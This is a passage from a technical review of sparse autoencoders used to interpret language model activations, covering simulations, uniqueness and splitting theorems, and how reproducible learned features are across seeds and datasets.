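Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and most autoencoders reconstructed the activations worse. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed them better, but their latents moved further from the true features. The researchers conclude that these autoencoders exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Strengthening the correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, improving reconstruction and slightly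 lowering F1.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports a more extreme failure. The simulation had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 were active at once. The dictionaries matched these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

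This was a hard test. If every active feature has an intensity of 1, reading one of them along its own direction also picks up interference from the other 19, typically of size √(19/100), or about 0.44. The same estimate gives about 0.21 for the larger benchmark. Even so, a TopK autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly in one of the two versions of the data, so that version contained enough information to identify them.

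In simulations, a dictionary can reconstruct most of the variance while finding hardly any of the true features. This weakens any argument based on reconstruction error, including one based on its steady fall in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

### What the simulations assume

These simulations show that splitting, absorption and invented combinations can all arise when the features are discrete, so finding these patterns in a language model doesn't refute a fixed list of features. The simulations can't show that a real network has such a list, because they all begin with one.

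Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the stronger conclusion that the bottleneck is the autoencoder and not the linear representation hypothesis, because autoencoders struggle even when the hypothesis holds perfectly. They are responding to the common suggestion that autoencoders perform badly on language models because the hypothesis may not hold exactly. Their claim that autoencoders struggle even when it does hold is well supported. But a language model could have both problems, and a simulation designed to exclude one of them can't show that language models don't have it.

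They also argue that their simulation is realistic because it reproduces several patterns that researchers have seen in language models, including the trade-off between precision and recall and the gap between autoencoders and probes. This is some evidence that the simulation resembles a network in the relevant ways. The evidence would be stronger if simulations without discrete features failed to reproduce these patterns.

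Many of the settings are also guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly the features are correlated or how hierarchical they are. They estimate that the directions in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether such a model has a billion features, or whether it has a definite number of them.

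They suggest building simulations on rival hypotheses about how networks represent things, and checking which of them make autoencoders behave as they do on language models. One such simulation could use features that are curves or surfaces instead of single directions. This could provide evidence about the networks themselves, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that autoencoders are hard to evaluate on such data. The usual scores match each latent to one true direction, and a curve has no single direction.

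## Mathematical results on uniqueness and division

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, whereas a simulation shows only what an autoencoder does with one set of features. Two groups of theorems about sparse dictionaries seem to disagree. The first implies that only one efficient dictionary can fit a given set of activations. The second implies that a dictionary will usually keep dividing its latents as its size increases. The two groups start from different assumptions. Shi and colleagues note in their review of superposition that results which appear to conflict often rest on different assumptions about the decoder, the distribution of feature values and the error allowed.

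### When only one dictionary fits

Peng and colleagues begin with a single assumption, which they call a postulate:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form, where *f*(*x*) is the activation for a text *x*. The columns of *A* are the *M* feature directions, which the researchers call atomic, and each has length one. The vector *z*(*x*) lists their intensities, which are never negative, and at most *K* are above zero. *M* is the size of the dictionary, and *K* is its description length, the largest number of atoms needed for any text.

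The postulate also requires the directions to be well separated, in a sense called the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma\, \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This ensures that only one list of *K* intensities can produce a given activation. If two different lists produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries and *A* would send it to zero, which would violate the condition.

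The condition also limits how close two directions can be. Setting one entry of *v* to 1 and another to −1 shows that their cosine similarity can't exceed 1 − γ², which is 0.75 when γ is 0.5. When *K* is at least 2, the dictionary can't contain "blue", "square" and a "blue square" direction halfway between them, because adding the first two and subtracting √2 times the third gives zero.

Uniqueness also requires the texts to be varied enough. Peng and colleagues call *z* rich if, for every set of *K* atoms, the intensities that occur don't fit into any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. When *K* is 2, this means that if the intensities of any two atoms are plotted against each other, with one point per text, the points don't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. So every pair of atoms has to occur together in some texts, and the ratio between their intensities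 has to take infinitely many values.

Earlier work, including a 2015 paper by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, had shown that if the intensities are rich, no other dictionary with exactly the same size and description length fits the activations. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues extends this to competitors of other sizes. Suppose a second dictionary has *m* latents, uses at most *k* of them at once, meets the isometry condition for its own *k*, and reproduces every activation exactly. Then:

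- *k* is at least *K*, so no exact dictionary has a shorter description length.
- If *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*, the second dictionary is the atomic one with its latents in a different order.
- If *m* is smaller than *M*, then *k* is at least 2*K*, so a smaller dictionary needs at least twice the description length.

The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that are no sparser than the atomic one. The atoms are therefore the most compact exact description, but other exact descriptions may exist.

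Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" and do without "tree" and "sidewalk". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need another word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Their vocabulary would be as large as before, and their descriptions would be longer.

The proof works because a dictionary has only finitely many sets of *k* latents. When *K* is 2, for example, the activations of texts whose two active atoms are "tennis" and "England" lie in a plane. Each set of *k* latents in the competing dictionary covers some part of that plane, and because the intensities are rich, one of these sets must cover all of it. A single latent can't span a plane, so *k* is at least 2. If *k* is exactly 2, the two latents span the same plane as the two atoms. The same is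 true for "tennis" and "Djokovic". These two planes meet in one line, the "tennis" direction, so the two pairs of latents must share a latent that lies along it. Repeating this for each atom recovers the whole atomic dictionary.

To prove the result about smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the latents that reconstruct it. Hall's marriage theorem implies that every atom can be paired with its own latent unless some group of atoms is linked to fewer latents than it has members. Peng and colleagues prove that no such group exists if *k* is less than 2*K*, so the dictionary must have at least *M* latents.

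For almost all choices of atomic directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is much higher. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with more latents than dimensions then needs

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini embedding model, a dictionary only 10% too small would have to use more than 300 latents on some inputs.

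Theorem 1 shows that if a network has an exact sparse description of this kind, it has only one efficient description, but none of this shows that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could treat such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since the dictionaries that researchers train vary with size, sparsity and random seed. They answer that these dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them.

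### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Theorem 2, which they call the recovery principle, covers approximate dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms. It assumes that training finds a dictionary whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible, among dictionaries with *m* latents, at most *K* of them active and directions that meet the isometry condition. It also makes three assumptions about the training data:

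- Exactly *K* atoms are active on each input. (Peng and colleagues describe this as a simplification.)
- Whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent at least a fixed fraction of the time.
- The active intensities vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and no combination of values is much rarer or much more common than the others.

Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the *m* most common. The dictionary recovers every atom for which

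$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered when one latent points in nearly the same direction and detects the atom with an F1 close to 1. The constant *C* depends on how close the match must be, but not on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so the condition covers more atoms, starting with the most common.

The proof begins with a dictionary that contains only the *m* most common atoms. It makes errors only when a rarer atom is active, so its average error is at most *K* times *T*(*m*), and a nearly optimal dictionary can't do much worse. If an atom's frequency is much greater than this error, the nearly optimal dictionary must reconstruct very accurately most of the combinations that include the atom.

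The harder step is to show that the dictionary uses the right latents. A large dictionary might cover the "tennis" and "England" plane with many different sets of latents, each covering a small patch. But the isometry condition forces nearby activations to have similar latent values, so the dictionary must use only one set across some patch of reasonable size. A flat patch determines the rest of its plane. As in Theorem 1, comparing planes that share one atom then isolates that atom.

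Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as fairly weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to *i*^−α, with α above 1, the number of atoms the theorem guarantees grows like *m*^(1−1/α), where *m* is the size of the dictionary. With α at 1.32, the value that would explain the reconstruction curve for Gemma 2 9B, the theorem guarantees only about 2.3 times as many atoms when the dictionary is 32 times as large. The guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

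The constant *C* is also enormous. Even if every other quantity in the published proof takes its most favourable value, *C* is above 10³⁰⁰⁰ when *K* is 32 and above 10¹⁹ when *K* is 2. Since *pᵢ* can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing until the atoms missing from the dictionary are almost never active. It describes what happens eventually, so it can't be used to determine whether 4,096 or 131,072 latents are enough. The evidence that recovery happens at practical sizes comes from simulations, in which dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and from the latents that persist across real dictionaries.

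The guarantee is weak, but its proof has been checked. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the theorems in their final form, reviewed the proofs themselves, and published versions they had checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

### Parents and children

Strict parents violate the second assumption about the data, because "dog" is never absent when "labrador" is active. Theorem 3 covers a simple version of this case, in which atoms come in families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, so are its parent and exactly one child. Each child must appear in a minimum share of the family's texts, and different families must sometimes occur apart. The intensities of active atoms again vary over the full range from 0 to 1.

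The dictionary then recovers all three members of any family that is common enough. The threshold has the same form as in Theorem 2, but the tail begins after the *m*/3 most common families because each family needs three latents. The proof uses two facts: all of a family's texts share only the parent, and the texts about one child share both the parent and that child.

Recovery is weaker here than in Theorem 2. The theorem guarantees a latent that fires on nearly the right texts for each member, but not that all three directions are right. Activity can move between a parent *p* and a child *c* without changing the activation:

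$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + t\,z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - t\,a_p)$$

For any *t* ≥ 0, both latents on the right fire on the same texts as the atoms on the left. Two dictionaries could therefore have different directions for "labrador" even though their "labrador" latents fire on the same texts.

A negative *t* would produce absorption by adding some of the parent's direction to the child latent. As in the simulations, this becomes inaccurate when the child is too strong relative to the parent. Theorem 3 sets no limit on how much stronger the child can be, so no negative *t* works for every text.

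The theorem rules out absorption partly by assuming that intensities vary in a way that makes absorption inaccurate, whereas the simulations that produced complete absorption used fixed intensities. Which assumption is closer to a real network is an empirical question.

### Why an L1 penalty favours division

Dorrell starts from the training objective and does not assume that the activations come from atoms. The loss is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty, weighted by 2λ to simplify later formulas. The latents can take whatever non-negative values minimise this loss, so the results describe an ideal dictionary, without the limitations of an ordinary autoencoder's encoder.

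No small change can lower the loss at a minimum. Suppose a dictionary has a parent latent and a child latent whose directions are separated by an angle θ. A small step δ towards absorption, like those in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The parent's activity would fall by δ*z_c*, where *z_c* is the child's activity. The child's direction would lengthen by about δ cos θ, so the child would have to fire slightly more once its direction is scaled back to length one. On average, the two latents' total activity would fall by about δ(1 − cos θ) times the child's mean activity.

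The obstacle is any input where the child is active and the parent isn't, because the parent latent's value would become negative there. To prevent this, the parent latent has to rise by a constant on every input, with the decoder's offset cancelling the effect. The constant is δ times the child's highest activity while the parent is off. The original pair is stable only if this cost is at least as large as the saving:

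$$(1-\cos\theta)\;\text{mean}(z_c) \;\le\; \max_{\text{parent off}} z_c$$

Dorrell's full condition applies to all the latents together. Divide each latent's activity by its own mean, and let *u*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the list of results for input *i*. Then, for every latent *d*,

$$1 - \cos\theta_d \;\in\; \text{conv}\left\{\,u^{(i)} : z_d^{(i)} = 0\,\right\}$$

The left side is a list with one entry for each latent, based on its angle to latent *d*. On the right, "conv" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points. While latent *d* is off, the other latents must vary widely enough for some weighted average of their activity to equal the left side.

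If a child latent never fires without its parent, the right side of the condition for a pair is zero, so the pair is unstable unless the two directions are identical. Dorrell concludes from this that the "dog" and "labrador" latents can't both fire on labradors.

Splitting restores stability by replacing the parent with mutually exclusive latents, such as one for each breed. If a breed appears on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1, its mean activity is 0.05, so the left side can't exceed 0.1 at any angle. The right side is 1, because the breed's latent reaches full strength while the latent for any other breed is off. Absorption has the same effect, since "labrador" and "dog but not labrador" are also mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

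A dictionary can pass this test without being optimal. Because the right side is a maximum, a single input that contains the child but not the parent may be enough to pass. In one simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The correct latents would have passed the test for pairs, but training still led to partial absorption.

Dorrell applied the test to a GPT-2 Small dictionary of 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gave roughly 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training. When Dorrell used the same dictionary on activations from four layers earlier, 146 pairs violated it.

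There were also violations on French Wikipedia, where a latent that normally responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely that some grammar latents never fired without it, which made it their parent. These violations show that the test can fail, so the dictionary's pass on the kind of data it was trained on is informative. But an L1 penalty would remove strict parents from a dictionary whether or not the network represents hierarchies.

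### Where division stops

The penalty also favors dividing features that aren't related as parent and child, because a single merged latent, as in the blue square example, needs less total activity than two separate ones. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore needs at most one active latent per input.

Inputs can share a latent if their activations lie on the same ray, a straight line that starts at the decoder's offset. The smallest dictionary that achieves the best possible loss has one latent for each ray that contains an activation farther than λ from the offset. When λ is very small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations.

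Dorrell also derives a rule for when extra latents stop helping. Imagine a new latent that points along the error left on one input and fires there at a small strength *a*. It reduces the squared error by about 2*a* times the length of that error, and it increases the penalty by 2λ*a*. The new latent is therefore worthwhile if the error is longer than λ. No extra latent can help if

$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert \le \lambda$$

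If a dictionary at a local minimum of the loss meets this condition, it is as good as any dictionary of any size.

So division can stop early for some data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. The offset settled at the centre of the cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. If the points had filled a disc instead, further division would have kept lowering the loss until each direction among the points had its own latent.

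Even when the number of latents settles, it may differ from the number of features. Suppose a network represents one property along a single line, with values on both sides of the median. These values form two rays, so the dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions. Dorrell uses this to explain why the dictionaries Xiaoqing Sun and co-workers (2025) made for Gemma 2 had pairs of latents with opposite directions, which were active on 10% to 50% of the data. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed latents to take negative values.

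### How both results can hold

Both groups of results can apply to the same data. Suppose two atoms are at right angles, and their intensities vary so that the activations all have length 1 and are spread evenly over the directions between the atoms. The table compares dictionaries that have evenly spaced latents and reconstruct these activations exactly.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Most latents active at once | Average total activity |
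|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the atoms) | 90° | 2 | 1.273 |
| 3 | 45° | 2 | 1.055 |
| 5 | 22.5° | 2 | 1.013 |
| One for every direction | Close to 0° | 1 | 1.000 |

Under an L1 penalty, each extra latent lowers the loss by reducing total activity. With a cap of two active latents, the first three dictionaries all have zero loss. The cap adds no penalty for latents that fire within it, so once the dictionary contains the atoms, dividing them doesn't lower the loss. This may partly explain why the largest Gemini dictionary of Peng and colleagues, trained with a cap, has so many broad latents that usually fire alongside narrower ones.

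The cap doesn't favour two latents over five either, so it can't make the atoms unique. Their uniqueness depends on the isometry condition. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionaries with three and five latents violate the condition when two latents can be active. The last dictionary violates it because some of its directions are almost parallel, which leaves only the atoms. Peng and colleagues assume the condition for both the learned dictionary and the atoms, but their training loss doesn't enforce it.

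Richness puts merged latents at a disadvantage. If "blue" and "square" always have an intensity of 1, the activations with at least one of them lie on only three rays, for "blue" alone, "square" alone and both together. Three latents can then reconstruct every activation with only one active at a time, which is sparser than using the atoms even when sparsity is measured by the number of active latents. These three directions can also meet the isometry condition, which applies only to pairs when *k* is 1. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out this dictionary because it assumes richness, which fixed intensities lack. If the intensities varied, a "blue square" latent would be exact for only one ratio of blue to square.

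A finite collection of texts isn't rich either if *K* is at least 2, since a dictionary could give each text its own latent. Theorem 1 avoids this by assuming that the possible texts are infinitely varied. In practice, the data only need more variety than a competing dictionary's limited sets of latents can cover, and training sets usually contain far more activations than the dictionary has latents.

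Division also has diminishing returns. In the table, going from two latents to three lowers the average activity by 17%, while going from three to five lowers it by only 4%. In a dictionary of limited size, further division leaves fewer latents for features the dictionary lacks. Suppose all directions are at right angles and all intensities are 1. A latent for a missing feature then lowers Dorrell's loss by (1 − λ)² on each input where the feature is active. A latent for a combination of two features that already have their own latents lowers it by about 1.17λ − λ² on each input where both are active.

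The combination becomes the better choice when it is about 16 times as common as the missing feature if λ is 0.05, but only about three times as common if λ is 0.2. A growing dictionary with a light penalty should therefore mostly add common features at first, much as the recovery principle predicts, and divide its existing features later. Division should begin earlier if the penalty is heavier.

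The activations in the table come from two discrete atoms, but an L1 penalty would still divide them without end. Endless division would therefore be weak evidence against a fixed list of features. The uniqueness theorems are not evidence for such a list either, because they assume that one exists. A feature that traces a curve through activation space could also put activations on infinitely many rays, and an L1 dictionary would divide them in much the same way.

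### Checking the assumptions

Dorrell's conditions are easier to check because they involve only the learned latents and the errors those latents leave. The stopping rule, for example, doesn't seem to hold for the GPT-2 dictionary. Its penalty corresponds to a λ of about 2.3 for a typical token, while the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 in just the direction where they vary most. Many tokens probably have errors longer than λ, so more latents would lower the loss. This fits with Leask and colleagues' finding that larger GPT-2 dictionaries improved steadily.

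Researchers can show that a trained dictionary violates the isometry condition, but they would struggle to confirm that it satisfies it. Two latents that point in almost the same direction, or in opposite directions like those in Gemma 2, would violate the condition unless γ is close to zero. Confirming it would mean checking every set of 2*k* latents, or 256 at a time in the largest Gemini dictionary. A common shortcut is to check that no two latents have a cosine similarity with an absolute value above 1/(2*k* − 1), about 0.004 here. But among 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.018 in absolute value, so the dictionary would fail this check even if it satisfied the condition.

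Richness can't hold literally for many natural features. It requires every set of *K* atoms to occur together, but a word can't begin with both S and T. Theorem 2 is more realistic in this respect because it doesn't need every combination to occur. It does need active intensities to vary freely. Researchers could test this on pairs of latents by measuring how much the ratio of their activations changes between inputs. For a parent and child pair, they could measure how often the child's activation is stronger. These measurements would apply to the network's features only if the latents match them.

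The quantities that determine recovery are harder to observe. *T*(*m*) depends on the frequencies of atoms that the dictionary hasn't found, and nobody knows *K*, which probably isn't the same for every input. The postulate requires the activations to be exact sums of a few atoms, but real dictionaries always leave some error. It is hard to tell whether that error occurs because the dictionary is too small or because part of the activation isn't a sparse sum.

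## Retraining with different seeds and data

An autoencoder's weights start at random values, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. If a network has one best dictionary and training finds it, two runs with different seeds on the same activations should return the same latents. In the controls described earlier, 94% of latents matched in small GPT-2 dictionaries, but only 54.5% matched in the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary of Peng and colleagues.

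### Matching latents across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The 12th latent in one run may correspond to the 30,000th in another, so they matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one-to-one across two dictionaries and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7, and as an orphan otherwise.

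Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared only 30%. For Pythia, the similarities formed two distinct groups, one high and one low, so the threshold of 0.7 for counting a latent as shared isn't arbitrary.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. The share of latents with no counterpart in any other run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

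Overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders diverge with scale, and that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features a network truly uses. However, the number of matched latents can rise while their share falls, as happened in the Gemini controls, so a growing dictionary can still gain reproducible latents.

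### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and the researchers call these stable. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

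Latents that fire more often are generally more reproducible. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a similar trend for Pythia 160M, where the average similarity of matched latents rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most common. Paulo and Belrose's most common latents appeared in all nine runs and their rarest in only one, but many orphans fired more often than latents found in every run.

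Shared latents are also easier to interpret on average, though some orphans have clear meanings. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The algorithm paired this orphan with a latent that responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, so a researcher who had only the other dictionary would have missed the latent for country names.

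In GPT-2, the unstable latents mostly tracked spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro", while the stable ones more often tracked grammatical roles and phrases such as "no longer". Removing a set of stable latents worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

### Differences between kinds of autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK autoencoders, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every dictionary.

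| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but this doesn't account for the whole difference. The dictionaries in the second and third rows explain nearly the same amount of variance, yet the L1 dictionary has far more stable latents. A possible reason is that many dictionaries can have the same loss under a cap on active latents, whereas an L1 penalty also ranks them by total activity. That leaves fewer ways for runs to differ, even if the dictionary with the lowest penalty doesn't contain the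 true features.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK above the standard L1 autoencoder. They measured the average similarity of all matched pairs instead of counting the pairs above a threshold, and the TopK dictionaries scored 0.80. Their standard autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired, which matched poorly and lowered the average. They also chose the settings that gave each method its highest consistency. The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that matched, so it doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

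### Training on different text

If a network has its own fixed set of features, dictionaries trained on different text should also find the same features, at least those that both texts use. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections: their full corpus, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts.

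For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similar text therefore does not guarantee that a method will find similar directions. But principal component analysis is a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate two components by a large angle when their variances are nearly equal.

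Retraining on the same text is a better comparison. The Gemini controls had match rates of 87.0% with 4,096 latents and 54.5% with 32,768. If the rate for 16,384 latents lies between these, retraining alone may cause much of the mismatch between collections.

Dorrell's optimality test of a GPT-2 dictionary shows the effect of changing the text without retraining the dictionary. The dictionary passed the test on web text, for all 14 million pairs of latents and for samples of up to 100 latents. English Wikipedia also produced no violations among pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. In code, a latent for stray spaces fired on indentation in general, while a latent that responds to islands and beaches in web text fired only on nested indentation. The islands latent therefore never fired without the spaces latent, which violates the optimality condition.

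A dictionary that is optimal for web text is not optimal for code, even though the network is the same. Even perfectly trained autoencoders would learn somewhat different dictionaries from different text, so these differences are weaker evidence against a fixed set of features than differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

### Why runs disagree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that under certain conditions, as the dataset grows, a run on a fixed fraction of it will converge on the same latents as a run on all of it. The two conditions that matter most here are that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that every dictionary with that loss contains the same latents. If runs disagree, training may have stopped at a poor optimum, or several dictionaries may be equally good. The network may also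 have a long tail of rare features, with each run finding a different selection of them.

If poor optima were the whole explanation, better training should bring the runs together. Paulo and Belrose favour this explanation because the loss has many local minima. Overlap does rise with training. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at the smaller amounts. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Longer training can't entirely rule out poor optima, because a run can stay stuck in one. Dorrell's test can't either, because a poor local minimum would also pass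 it.

*PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between dictionaries for networks that solve physics equations, and calls them different but equally valid decompositions. Equally valid dictionaries would reconstruct the activations about equally well while dividing them differently. Low similarity alone doesn't support calling them equally valid, because poor training would also produce it.

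Gerasimov and colleagues have better evidence. They found the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents, and these captured other runs' unstable latents almost as well as that run's own. The runs seem to cover the same region of activation space but have different latents within it. However, the region is fairly large, occupying roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions by a measure that gives less weight to little-used dimensions. The stable latents occupy about 620 by the same measure.

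They also built a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had their own directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they did find the plane. The features were discrete by construction, so a failure to reproduce latents doesn't show that a network lacks discrete features. But a plane filled with a continuous range of directions could produce the same instability.

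If each run samples a long tail of features, orphans should be real features that turn up again as researchers add runs. The interpretable orphans support this, as does the fall in the share of orphans from 58% to 35% over nine runs. A larger dictionary should also contain more of a smaller one's rare latents than a second dictionary of the smaller size does. But in the Gemini results, fewer of the 32,768-latent dictionary's latents persisted in the larger dictionaries than had a match in a second dictionary of the same size. This is weak evidence against the long tail, because a persistent latent had to match twice and the largest dictionary allowed more active latents. A stronger test would be to look for the orphans from many small dictionaries in a single much larger one.

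### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report it routinely. Interpreting thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it if the next run returns different ones. Consistency is also necessary for canonical units, since a set of units can't be unique if every run finds a different set. Song and colleagues accept that a dictionary can be useful for exploratory work without being reproducible, but not for claims about causes or safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also recommends reporting stability across seeds, but advises researchers to describe a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

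Song and colleagues also propose consistency as a stand-in for accuracy when the true features are unknown. In simulations with as many latents as features, TopK autoencoders scored about 0.97 on both measures. With 160 latents for 80 features, accuracy was 0.95 but consistency was only 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the accuracy score covers only the 80 best matches, while the consistency score covers all 160 latents. Surplus latents can therefore make a dictionary look unreliable even if it contains every true feature.

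Gerasimov and colleagues improved reproducibility by combining the latents of dictionaries from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its score for editing one concept without affecting others fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The further training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, so the reconstruction objective seems to favour some directions that differ between runs.

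Other methods change the training itself. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports closer agreement between seeds for TopK and L1 dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. It also disputes the gains claimed for archetypal autoencoders, an earlier method that ties latents to examples in the data, arguing that the gains came from starting the runs with the same weights.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Shared starting weights may have inflated other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect their common start. Shared weights may also have raised the match rates that Ghosh and colleagues report. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started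 from different weights.

Runs with different seeds share an objective, so they can all produce the same error. In the simulations with a parent and child feature, an L1 penalty favoured a dictionary in which the parent latent failed to activate in some cases where the parent feature was present. Every well-trained run should converge on that dictionary, so the high stability of L1 autoencoders doesn't show that their latents are more accurate.

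When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, though automated interpretability scores could still be high. The autoencoders' objective alone therefore can't explain the agreement on the real GPT-2, which must depend on structure that the network acquired in training.

That structure need not consist of discrete units. Suppose a network represents a property as a position on a circle with no natural divisions, and two runs each produce eight latents spaced evenly around it. Wherever the latents fall, each one from the first run will be within 22.5 degrees of one from the second, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. All eight would count as reproducible, even though the network does not divide the circle into eight units.

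## Features that vary continuously

A network can represent the day of the week as a position on a loop, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. This loop is an example of a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which a network represents a continuously varying property. A sparse autoencoder can describe a manifold only with single directions.

### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose a network represents a property as an angle θ, with the activation (cos θ, sin θ). A latent whose direction is off by an angle φ does best by firing at strength cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. If *N* latents sit at equal intervals around the circle and only one can fire at a time, the hardest activation to reconstruct lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/*N* from each. The worst squared error is therefore

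$$\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right)$$

| Latents | Worst error, one latent firing | Average error, one latent firing | Average total activity, two neighbours firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

The number of latents needed to represent the circle depends on how much error is acceptable. Keeping the worst error to 1% takes 32 latents, and keeping it to 0.01% takes 315. A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, which removes all of its error. The positions of the latents on the circle are also arbitrary, since rotating the whole set leaves the errors unchanged.

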